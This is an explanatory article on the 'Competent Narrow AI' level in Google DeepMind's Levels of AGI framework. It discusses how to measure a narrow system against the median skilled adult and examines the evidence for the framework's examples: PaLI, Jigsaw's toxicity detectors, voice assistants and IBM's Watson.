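# "Competent Narrow AI": Level 2 for narrow systems in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

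## What "Competent Narrow AI" means in the Levels of AGI table

Competent Narrow AI is a category for AI systems that do one clearly scoped task, or a set of such tasks, at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. It is one cell of a table that eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in November 2023. The table sorts AI systems by how well they perform compared with people and by how wide a range of tasks they cover. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein et al., 2023) presents the table as a shared vocabulary for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it uses to mean a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

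In the column for general systems, every cell from Level 2 upward is marked "not yet achieved", so much of the table describes systems that did not exist when the researchers drew it up. The column for narrow systems, which includes Competent Narrow AI, lists many familiar pieces of software.

### Levels instead of a finish line

Morris and colleagues suggest that a hundred AI experts would probably give a hundred related but different definitions of AGI. They examined nine existing definitions, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, and found that several correspond to different levels on a single scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the time were already AGI, a view that matches the lowest general level that involves any AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which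 Morris and colleagues place near the top, at the 99th percentile of human skill. An older definition by their co-author Shane Legg falls in between. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore have different levels in mind.

The scheme is modeled on the scale for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from 0 to 5. Morris and colleagues credit that scale with clarifying discussion of policy and progress in autonomous vehicles. They wanted a similar scale for AGI, with each level linked to metrics, known risks and suitable ways for AI to work with people.

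SAE's levels describe how much of the driving the car does, while the Levels of AGI table ranks skill. Morris and colleagues put the division of labour between person and machine on a separate scale of autonomy. The level numbers therefore do not match, and they estimate that a fully self-driving car, at SAE Level 5, would be a Level 4 or Level 5 narrow system. On the autonomy scale, they expect Competent Narrow AI to be good enough for "AI as a Tool", where a person keeps full control of the task and hands over the mundane parts. They think a narrow system would likely need to be one performance level higher to act as an AI consultant, which takes on a substantive role when a person calls on it.

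### Two axes and six levels

The rows of the table measure performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The two columns, narrow and general, measure generality, the range of tasks on which the system reaches that performance. A narrow system handles "a clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

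| Level | Threshold | A narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 that moved simulated blocks in response to typed commands |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker |
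| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence |

Level 2 covers a wide range of performance, from the median to just below the 90th percentile. A translation program that matches the median translator therefore gets the same label as one that outperforms 85% of translators.

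Level 1 compares a system with an unskilled human, but from Level 2 upward the percentiles refer to a sample of adults who have the skill. Morris and colleagues give the example of writing in English, where a system's percentile comes only from comparison with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

Suppose twenty out of a hundred adults can program, and a system writes better code than five of those twenty. It outperforms 85 of the hundred adults, because the other eighty cannot write working code. But the rating compares it only with the adults who can program, which puts it at the 25th percentile. It would have to match ten of the twenty to be Competent. If the comparison included all adults, many mediocre systems would qualify.

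Summaries of the table tend to omit the word "skilled". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), for example, sets the threshold for Competent at outperforming more than 50% of people. (It also rates AlphaGo superhuman, one level above its place in the table.) But readers can also overestimate what "skilled" requires. In the English example it means literate and fluent, which includes most adults in an English-speaking country. A system can reach the median of that group and still write much worse than the median journalist.

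The other axis, generality, is cruder because it has only two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace these with five degrees of generality, the highest of which covers the full suite of human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, presents their scheme as a criticism of the narrow-or-general split. The criticism seems fair, and it applies to this cell. A detector that only flags abusive comments and a voice assistant that sets timers, plays music and answers factual questions both count as narrow, and the table doesn't show that the assistant handles a wider range of tasks.

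### The systems in the cell

Morris and colleagues list five kinds of system as Competent Narrow AI:

- toxicity detectors, which flag abusive or hateful language in online comments, with the work of Google's Jigsaw unit as the example;
- smart speakers, by which they mean the voice assistants Siri, Alexa (Amazon) and Google Assistant;
- visual question answering systems, which take a picture and a question about it and return an answer, such as Google's PaLI;
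- Watson, the IBM question-answering system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011;
- the best large language models of 2023, for a subset of tasks such as writing short essays and simple coding.

"Levels of AGI" describes these placements as approximations, based on the published literature or the authors' experience with deployed products. It adds that an unambiguous classification would need a standardized benchmark, which the authors did not try to build.

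The last entry differs from the other four. Siri, for example, is listed as a product, whereas language models are listed only for particular tasks. The same models also appear in the general column, where ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini are the examples of Emerging AGI (Level 1). Morris and colleagues explain in a note to the table that a general system may perform a narrow subset of tasks at a higher level than it manages overall. Morris (2024) repeats the point in *Levels of AGI*, a short summary she wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, where she classes generative language models as Emerging AGI but says they reach Competent or even Expert performance on some narrow tasks.

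Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that Morris and colleagues put existing systems in the Competent Narrow cell and denied them "any level of genuine AGI". One could defend the second claim by reserving "genuine" for Level 2 and above in the general column, since Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches most earlier ideas of AGI. But they never put a language model as a whole in the Competent Narrow cell. For a chatbot, the label needs to name a task, such as "Competent at short essays", because it has no clear meaning without one.

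### Six principles, and the two that bear on placement

Morris and colleagues derived the table from six principles that they think any definition of AGI should meet. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should consider generality and performance together. It should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks without requiring a body. It should go by a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. It should use ecologically valid tasks, meaning ones that resemble real tasks people value, and it should mark stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

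The principles about potential and ecological validity matter most when placing a narrow system. Under the principle of potential, it is enough to demonstrate that a system can do the task at the required level. Morris and colleagues argue that if a rating depended on deployment, it would be affected by law, social acceptance and safety worries, none of which is a fact about ability. A toxicity detector can therefore be Competent even if no website has ever adopted it. Likewise, the fact that millions of people talk to voice assistants does not by itself show how well an assistant does any task compared with a skilled adult.

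Morris and colleagues want the demonstration to be ecologically valid, meaning that it uses tasks people value. They count social and artistic value as well as economic value, and accept that this may mean giving up traditional AI metrics that are easy to automate but don't capture the skills people care about. For the toxicity detector, a suitable task would be something like classifying the comments a moderator actually faces, including sarcasm and misspellings. A high score on a tidy set of labelled sentences would be weaker evidence.

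The two principles can lead to different ratings, as they do in the only case that Morris and colleagues discuss at any length. They rate DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, as Expert Narrow AI. They reason that it draws better pictures than most people can, but that its malformed hands and illegible lettering keep it from Level 4. They add that in practice it may be only Competent, because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best work. As evidence, they cite user studies of prompting and online marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sell their prompts. Either level is therefore defensible, depending on whether the rating reflects what skilled or ordinary users get from the system. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate deployed rather than idealized performance.

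I think that is compatible with the principle of potential if a system doesn't have to be deployed but does have to be tested under realistic conditions of use. An unreleased system can then earn the label, provided the people operating it in the test resemble those who would operate it later. Anyone who assigns a level should at least state which of the two situations it describes. The DALL-E 2 argument also uses the wrong comparison group, "most people." The paper's own rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw, and against them the Expert rating is much less obvious.

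### Versions and reception

The table has changed little since it appeared. Morris and colleagues updated the paper on 5 January 2024. That July, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) published the scheme as a position paper, *Position*, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. A further revision, dated 24 September 2025, renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". Both names are still in use and refer to the same threshold.

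The September 2025 revision left the examples of Competent Narrow AI unchanged from January 2024. The entry for language models, "SOTA LLMs" (state-of-the-art large language models), gives no year, so a reader of the 2025 version could mistake it for a judgement on the models of 2025 rather than those of 2023.

In December 2024, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* described the scheme as "one framework gaining popularity". Morris said that year in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that people appreciate having "a very practical, empirical definition". The article also lists questions the Levels of AGI paper leaves open, including which tasks to test and how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". It still was in March 2026, when *Measuring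 Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Morris and Legg co-wrote, described the levels as "a first step" and proposed a way to measure people and machines on the same tasks.

Another concern is that Google employees wrote these thresholds and chose the examples, and three of the five entries in the Competent Narrow cell are Google's own work: Jigsaw, Google Assistant and PaLI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) audits definitions of AGI for who wrote them, who gains from them and who may revise them. It argues that an author's interest in a criterion weakens the criterion as a public standard without making it false. A Level 2 rating is modest, so the conflict of interest is probably mild here. It would be more serious in the general column, where a company could announce that it had reached AGI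 by its own definition.

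## How to test whether a system matches the median skilled adult

Morris and colleagues define Level 2 by a percentile but supply no benchmark for measuring one. They explain that designing it would be immensely complex and that people from many organisations and disciplines ought to take part. Most of the complexity they describe belongs to general systems, where somebody has to choose a set of tasks to stand for cognitive work as a whole. With a narrow system the task is already chosen, and the definition implies the rest of the test fairly directly:

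1. Fix the task, the test items and the scoring rule.
2. Decide which adults count as skilled, and recruit a sample of them.
3. Give the people and the system the same items under the same conditions.
4. Compute the share of the people whom the system outperforms. Level 2 requires at least half.
5. State the uncertainty around that share.

The first step is to specify what the task includes and how it will be scored. "Comment moderation" might mean flagging abuse, choosing a penalty or handling appeals, and a system could rank high on one of these and low on another. A scoring rule that penalises missed abuse will favour a different system from one that penalises false alarms. Testers should settle both the task and the scoring rule before seeing any results, because otherwise they could easily pick the version on which the system does best.

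Burnell and colleagues also want the test items to be private, so that they cannot have been in the system's training data, and to come in a mix of formats, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores. An independent third party should, in their view, audit the tasks and the results.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has a system that labels online comments as abusive or acceptable. It gives the same 200 comments to the system, 100 trained moderators and 100 adults with no moderation training, then scores them all on accuracy. The system outscores 54 of the moderators and 92 of the untrained adults.

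The system looks Expert compared with the untrained adults, because 92% is above the 90% threshold. But Level 2 depends on the comparison with the moderators, and by that measure the system is barely Competent. The untrained group is still useful for testing Level 1.

But 54 out of 100 is weak evidence even for Level 2. A different hundred moderators would probably have produced a different count, and the usual 95% confidence interval estimates how different:

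p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of the sample that the system outperforms, and n is the number of people in it. With p = 0.54 and n = 100, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 100), or about 0.098. The interval runs from about 44% to 64%, so the system may well be worse than the median moderator.

To tell 54% from 50%, the company has to shrink the margin to four percentage points. Solving for n gives 1.96² × 0.54 × 0.46 / 0.04², or about 600 moderators. But if the true share is 54%, about half of all samples of 600 will come out below 54% and fail to rule out 50%. For a four-in-five chance of a clear result, the company would need about 1,200 moderators. Establishing Level 2 takes far fewer moderators when the system is well above the median. If it outscores 60 out of 100, the interval is already just above 50%.

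The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which is reliable only in large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a system answers every question correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certain. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an older formula that works better in small samples.

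Their simulations concern test questions, but the same arithmetic applies to a count of people. For 54 out of 100, the Wilson interval is almost unchanged, at 44% to 63%. For 92 out of 100, it is 85% to 96%, so the result does not show that the system is Expert, even compared with the untrained adults.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from which people took part, and the choice of comments adds more. Suppose the moderators' accuracy centres on 85%, with about two-thirds of them between 81% and 89%. On 200 comments, the standard error of the system's accuracy is about 2.5 points. If the system scored 2.5 points lower, it would fall from the 54th percentile to about the 30th. Giving everyone the same comments reduces this uncertainty, because a hard batch lowers the moderators' scores too. But when skilled people have similar accuracy, a small difference in accuracy still makes a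 large difference in rank.

Comments from the same thread are a further problem, because a system that misreads one will often misread the next. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small tests with grouped questions, even the standard correction for grouping gave unreliable confidence intervals. Generative systems can also answer the same item differently on different runs, which Burnell and colleagues list as a separate source of uncertainty. The company should run such a system several times and report the spread of results.

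### Who counts as skilled

The choice of comparison group can change a rating more than any of this. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model scored in around the top 10% of test takers on the US bar exam. The score falls roughly there on charts from February sittings in Illinois, but most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. Among first-time candidates, the same score is at about the 62nd percentile, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Among people who passed, it is slightly below the median. Under the thresholds in the Levels of AGI table, the score would count as Expert, Competent or below Competent, depending on the group.

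*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) turns this point into a general objection, arguing that people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools that performing "at the level of a human" has no fixed meaning. The skilled-adults rule answers part of the objection by excluding people who cannot do the task, but it doesn't settle how much skill is enough. A "trained moderator" might have had one day of training or five years on the job. If the bar is as low as in the English-writing example, the sample should be a cross-section of working moderators, including the mediocre ones.

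Recent benchmarks have used more carefully recruited participants than that, but with a different aim. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests how well language models predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, used experts who had not helped build the benchmark for its human comparison. Nearly three-quarters of them held doctorates, and the organisers matched each person's field to the questions, so a biologist's poor guesses about physics could not lower the human score. The matching is worth copying for any task with specialties, including moderation in several languages.

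*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in choosing and interpreting machine-learning experiments, recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is too demanding to be a good guide to Level 2, because a system exactly at the median of such experts would beat the better of two randomly chosen ones only a quarter of the time. A system that loses to the baseline may therefore still be Competent.

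Readers can check these choices only if the testers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and much of it applies to other subjects. Testers who follow it report who the human participants were, how they were recruited, how they performed, how that performance was elicited and how the human test differed from the AI test. If there is no human baseline, testers explain why and provide another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues note that reports sometimes describe scores as "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise.

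### Whether people may use tools

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a baseline may use tools, including AI tools, and think the answer may depend on the task. In their example, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who lacks modern safety aids would be uninformative, since the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. Burnell and colleagues require, at a minimum, that people have the same tools as the system. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but acknowledge that this can make it unclear which ability a test measures. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system looks the events up on the internet.

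Two benchmarks from late 2026 set different limits on how their human participants could use AI. *AppSci-Bench* tests whether language models can build AI agents. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The automated system they were compared with also used Opus 4.8, so the comparison mostly measures what a person adds to the model. The automated system trailed the better human attempt on most tasks, but two people per task are too few to compute a percentile. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same AI coder as the AI systems, but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. This reduced the effect of differences in coding ability while ensuring that the benchmark tested the experts' own judgement.

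The *TasteVal* rule seems better for rating a skill. It allows tools that are incidental to the skill and excludes those that do the skilled work themselves. Moderators would get the site's rules and the surrounding thread, but no automatic abuse flags. The driving example applies instead to deciding whether to replace the present arrangement. A website deciding whether to install the system should compare it with moderators who have whatever flags they use now. That baseline will rise as the tools improve, so a rating that depends on it should include a date and a list of the tools.

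### At its best or in ordinary use

A system's score also depends on who operates it. DALL-E 2, for example, can be rated Expert or Competent depending on who writes the prompts. The principle of potential over deployment seems to support the higher rating.

That principle, though, is meant to keep legal, social and ethical obstacles out of the rating, and awkward prompting is none of these. It partly reflects the system, which needs carefully worded requests to produce its best pictures. The Expert rating doesn't measure only the system either, because if a professional prompt writer gets Expert pictures out of DALL-E 2, some of the skill is the writer's.

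The gap between the two ratings can be large. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what the condition might be and where to seek care. When given the scenarios directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. These people did worse than a control group that could use any other method, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

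The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. And when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often omitted it from their answers. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all well behind those of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with simulated ones, which scored better than real people and predicted their results poorly. A tester who wants a rating for ordinary use therefore needs to recruit ordinary users to work with the system, as well as skilled adults for the baseline.

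A moderation system that runs by itself avoids most of this, but someone still has to set the cut-off at which it flags a comment. A developer can tune the cut-off to the test set and get a score that the system wouldn't reach on a real website. It is fairer to test the system at the setting customers would receive. A tester who also reports the system's best result should put it beside the ordinary one and note who operated the system and how.

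### Who controls the test

In his June 2026 audit of definitions of AGI, Aguilera Briones gives the Levels of AGI scheme high marks for making generality explicit and for stating what role autonomy plays, but only partial marks for testability, for its comparison class and for stability over time. He objects that the percentile levels need further specification, and that the laboratory that wrote the scheme keeps the power to choose the benchmark, certify the results and revise the scheme. He did the scoring alone, and acknowledges that independent raters have yet to test his method.

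The complaint about percentiles is fair. The exact cut-offs of 50, 90 and 99 mean little until someone has chosen which people to compare the system with and how to score the results. The complaint about revision is also fair. The authors renamed Level 4 in 2025 without needing anyone's approval. That change was harmless, but they could move a threshold in the same way.

The framework that Burnell and colleagues had published three months earlier addresses part of this criticism. It describes how to test a system, collect a human baseline and combine the two into a profile. The profile gives the percentage of people the system outperforms in each of ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Independent audits would shift some of the certification away from the laboratory.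 But this framework also comes from Google DeepMind, and it specifies no outside body to approve changes. Its published profiles cover only hypothetical systems.

It also uses a different comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, because they want to compare systems with the broad range of human ability. For a widely shared skill such as reading, this sample would be close to the skilled adults in the Levels of AGI table, but for comment moderation it would be more like the 100 untrained adults in the example, against whom a barely Competent system seemed Expert. A tester could use the same procedure for a narrow system but would have to recruit different people.

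*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar-sounding standard, the "well-educated adult", but applies it differently. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains and adds up how much of each a system can handle, using specified tasks that anyone can assess by hand. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These scores measure progress toward a fixed list of abilities, so GPT-5's score does not mean that it outperforms 57% of well-educated adults, and it cannot be converted into one of DeepMind's levels.

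The widest comparison group is everyone alive. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that many human baselines consist of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online crowd workers. They propose rating test items by the share of the world's population that could answer them, on a logarithmic scale. If the base is 10, a tenth as many people would succeed at each step up. Since nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, they have a language model estimate the world figure from the results of narrower groups, such as schoolchildren who took international tests. They report that their best method has low errors when checked against groups with known results. For a Level 2 rating, though, this scale has the same flaw as a comparison with untrained adults, to a greater degree. Most of the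 world's population cannot read English, so even a poor moderator of English comments would rank high.

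## Whether the paper's own examples meet the standard

Four of the five entries in the Competent Narrow cell name particular systems. Morris and colleagues cite a research paper for each of two entries, PaLI and Jigsaw's toxicity detectors. For the other two, Watson and the three voice assistants, they cite only the makers' product pages, consulted in October 2023. None of these sources shows how a system ranks among skilled adults, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and it is strongest for PaLI.

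### PaLI

*PaLI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest version of the model scored 84.3% on VQAv2, a widely used set of questions about photographs, and compares this with other models' scores. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a human score of 80.83% on the same test. PaLI therefore scored about 3.5 points higher than people.

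The scoring rule affects how to interpret that lead. Ten people answered each question. An answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave it, two-thirds if two did and one-third if only one did. The human score is calculated by checking each person's answer against the other nine. Only an exact match counts, so someone who writes "settee" when everyone else wrote "couch" scores zero.

This rule probably lowers the human score. People scored 95% on yes-or-no questions, which leave no choice of wording, but only 68% on open-ended questions. PaLI had trained on questions from the same dataset, so it could learn which words the annotators preferred. The annotators had no such practice, so part of PaLI's lead may come from being better at guessing the most common wording.

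An overall score can also hide a weakness on one type of question. Yan and colleagues announced that Alibaba's system had reached human parity with a score of 81.26%. But on questions with a numerical answer, it scored 72% and people scored 81%. They attribute this gap to the system's difficulty with counting objects and reading text in the picture. PaLI's result is a single percentage, so we can't tell from it whether PaLI had the same gap.

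PaLI has the best claim of the four entries to Level 2, provided the task is giving short answers about everyday photographs. Almost any sighted adult who reads English has this skill, so the annotators are a reasonable comparison group even though nobody selected them for ability. But their 80.83% is an average, and Level 2 depends on the median. If a minority of careless annotators pulled the average down, the median annotator scored higher, perhaps higher than PaLI. We would need the annotators' individual scores to find out.

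The claim is weaker for other kinds of question. PaLI scored 64.5% on a test that requires knowledge from outside the picture. It scored 73.3% on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people, but a separate service read the text in each picture for it. Chen and colleagues list no human score beside either result. VizWiz is probably the most ecologically valid of these tests, because blind people have a practical use for a system that answers such questions.

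### Toxicity detectors

Jigsaw's best-known detector is Perspective, a free service it launched in 2017. Perspective scores a short text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Jigsaw defines "toxic" as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

The paper that Morris and colleagues cite for this entry did not test Perspective. In *Which one is more toxic?*, Das, Saha and Das (2022) describe their own submission to a public contest that used data from Jigsaw. Jigsaw arranged 14,000 comments in pairs, and raters marked the more harmful comment in each pair by their own notion of toxicity. A majority vote decided the label. The contest therefore tested ranking by severity, which is a different task from deciding whether to flag a comment.

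The contest provided no training data, so Das and colleagues trained their models on older collections of labelled comments. Their best combination of five models agreed with the raters on 80.74% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The version they submitted reached 79.84% and came 145th out of 2,301, while the winner reached 81.39%. A much simpler method, which weighs short strings of letters, reached 78.57%.

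Such close scores suggest that disagreement among the raters limited what any model could achieve. Das and colleagues looked at the 100 worst errors of their best single model and judged that the human label was wrong in 68 cases, the model in three, and the two comments were equally toxic in 29. But "wrong" is hard to define here, because the raters were free to use their own notion of toxicity.

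The paper has no human baseline. One could calculate a percentile using the picture test's method, which is to check each rater against the majority of the others, do the same for the model, and count how many raters the model beats. But this would treat agreement with the majority as the skill being measured, which is questionable for toxicity.

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters per comment. The raters disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments, though the figure would be lower for ordinary comments because the sample deliberately included many borderline ones. With other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+. Kumar and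 colleagues call toxicity "an inherently subjective problem", unlike spam, where researchers can rely on expert raters. If they are right, there may be no agreed skill by which to identify the skilled adults.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw examined the effect of identity more directly in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They gave the same 25,500 comments to three pools of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and neither. Each comment got five ratings from each pool. On about 12% of comments, the average ratings from the "neither" and African American pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. The share was almost the same for the "neither" and LGBTQ pools. With only five ratings per pool, chance must account for some of these gaps. But 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which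 the pools agreed exactly.

The disagreements largely cancelled out. Overall, the "neither" pool was only slightly less likely than the LGBTQ pool to call a comment toxic, and it did not differ significantly from the African American pool. So the choice of raters might barely change a detector's overall rank but still change its rank on comments about gay or Black people.

The study's screening test also suggests a workable definition of skill. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of its 50 questions correctly, which showed that they could apply Jigsaw's definitions, whatever they personally found offensive. A company could screen moderators on its own written rules in the same way. A system that matched the median of the moderators who passed would be Competent at applying those rules, which is a narrower claim than being Competent at detecting toxicity.

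### Perspective's record

Kumar and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with their raters' judgments. The two matched for 98% of the comments that Perspective scored below 0.1, but for only about half of those it scored 0.9 or higher. Swearing caused many of the false alarms. For example, "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although every rater found it harmless. Of the comments whose toxicity Perspective most underrated, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

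A pilot for the same study comes closer to comparing Perspective with people. Raters agreed with one another 80% of the time on comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher, so a typical rater may do better than Perspective on them. They agreed 90% of the time on comments scored below 0.1, so Perspective may be at least as good as a typical rater at recognising harmless comments. The pilot used different comments, and agreement among raters is not quite the same measure as accuracy, so neither comparison gives a percentile for Perspective.

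Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. The errors they collect include:

- high scores for harmless sentences that name an identity, such as "I am a gay man", which Jigsaw itself reported in 2018;
- too many flags on African American English and on slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use;
- a score of 0.10 for an abusive Hindi word whose English equivalent scored 0.97;
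- a poor match with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, where its best F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.33 out of 1.

The last result is weaker evidence about Level 2 than the others, because Jigsaw built Perspective to detect toxicity, not political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. They add that it outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in real-world tests, though all of them did poorly. Those tests compared Perspective with other software, so they do not show where it would rank among human moderators.

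Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, so any rating of Perspective would need a date.

The evidence doesn't show that Perspective is Competent. It may well match a typical rater on plainly harmless comments, but it looks weaker on swearing, dialect and attacks on minorities, where a website most needs good judgement. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run only until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February, so new tests will soon be impossible. But Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which researchers can still compare with human ratings.

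### Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

The most widely reported scores for the voice assistants come from Loup Ventures, a venture capital firm that asked each one the same 800 questions. Search Engine Land's *Google Home wins smart speaker IQ test* lists the five types of question, with examples such as "Where is the nearest coffee shop?", "Who do the Twins play tonight?" and a request for a reminder to call someone at 2 p.m. The testers graded whether the assistant understood the question and whether it responded correctly.

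The table gives the share of correct responses in three rounds, as reported by MacRumors in *Siri on iOS Answered 78.5% of Queries Correctly in Latest Test* (2018), *Google Assistant Wins Another Open Question Test* (2018) and Digital Trends.

| Round | Google Assistant | Siri | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018, on phones | 85.5% | 78.5% | 61% |
| December 2018, on smart speakers | 87.9% | 74.6% | about 72% |
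| 2019, repeat of the July test | 93% | 83% | 80% |

In the December round, every assistant understood at least 99% of the questions, so nearly all the failures were wrong or missing responses. Siri did worse in that round, on a speaker, than it had on a phone five months earlier. The Levels of AGI table lists these systems as "smart speakers", so the December figures fit the entry best.

None of these reports gives a human score, and it isn't obvious who the skilled adults would be. Nearly everyone with a phone can find a coffee shop or set a reminder, and most adults would probably get well over 90% of such questions right, which would put all three assistants of 2018 below the median. Without a phone, few people could say who the Twins are playing tonight, and the assistants would score far higher. It seems fairer to let people use a phone, since the assistants can look things up too.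 But an assistant answers in seconds and leaves the user's hands free, and a tester who counted only answers given within ten seconds might well find all three Competent.

The OECD's AI capability indicators also put Siri at "level 2", but this does not support the DeepMind rating, because the OECD's levels describe types of task and involve no percentiles. The OECD places the most advanced language models at only about level 3.

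The makers have since begun to rebuild all three assistants around general language models. Amazon introduced Alexa+ in 2025, and Google announced the same year that Gemini would replace Google Assistant on phones and home speakers. In January 2026 Apple and Google said Gemini would help power a new version of Siri. The scores from 2018 and 2019 therefore come from tests of older software, and the rebuilt assistants may no longer belong in the narrow column.

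### Watson

In February 2011 Watson played a televised *Jeopardy!* match against Ken Jennings, who held the record for consecutive wins, and Brad Rutter, who had won more money on the show than anyone else. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. The skilled adults for this task are good *Jeopardy!* players, and Jennings and Rutter were among the best. One match is a small sample, and Watson's speed on the buzzer helped it, but the result still suggests Level 4, the 99th percentile, more than Level 2.

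The table in the Levels of AGI paper lists only "Watson (IBM)" and cites IBM's general page for the Watson brand. By 2023 IBM had used the name for more than a decade on business products that did quite different work. Watson's performance in the 2011 *Jeopardy!* match is not evidence of how well those products worked. *AGI Progress Report*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, describes IBM's promotion of the match and notes that some people overestimated the technology.

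In 2018 doctors at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, reported that the cancer treatments recommended by Watson for Oncology agreed with those of their panel of specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. This rate of agreement doesn't give Watson's percentile among oncologists. To get that, the hospital would have had to measure how often individual oncologists agreed with the same panel. If most of them did so in 95% of cases, Watson would fall below Level 2. The same year, the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by the product.

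IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022 and now uses the name watsonx for a set of tools that companies use to build their own AI applications. "Watson" can therefore mean a quiz-winning system that probably performed above Level 2, a medical product with no percentile ranking, or a toolkit that isn't designed for a single task.

### Objections to the placements

Few critics have disputed these placements in print. Critics of the Levels of AGI scheme have mostly objected to its percentiles, its split between narrow and general AI, or DeepMind's control over it. Few people have a stake in whether Siri is at Level 1 or Level 2, whereas a claim to have reached Competent AGI would matter a great deal. The scarcity of objections is therefore only weak evidence that the placements are right.

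Morris and colleagues could answer many objections with their caveat that the placements are approximate until a standardized benchmark exists. This is a reasonable defence of the PaLI entry, where the task is clear and the doubt is whether the system performs above or below the median. It works less well for Watson and the voice assistants, because no benchmark can settle their level until someone specifies the task.

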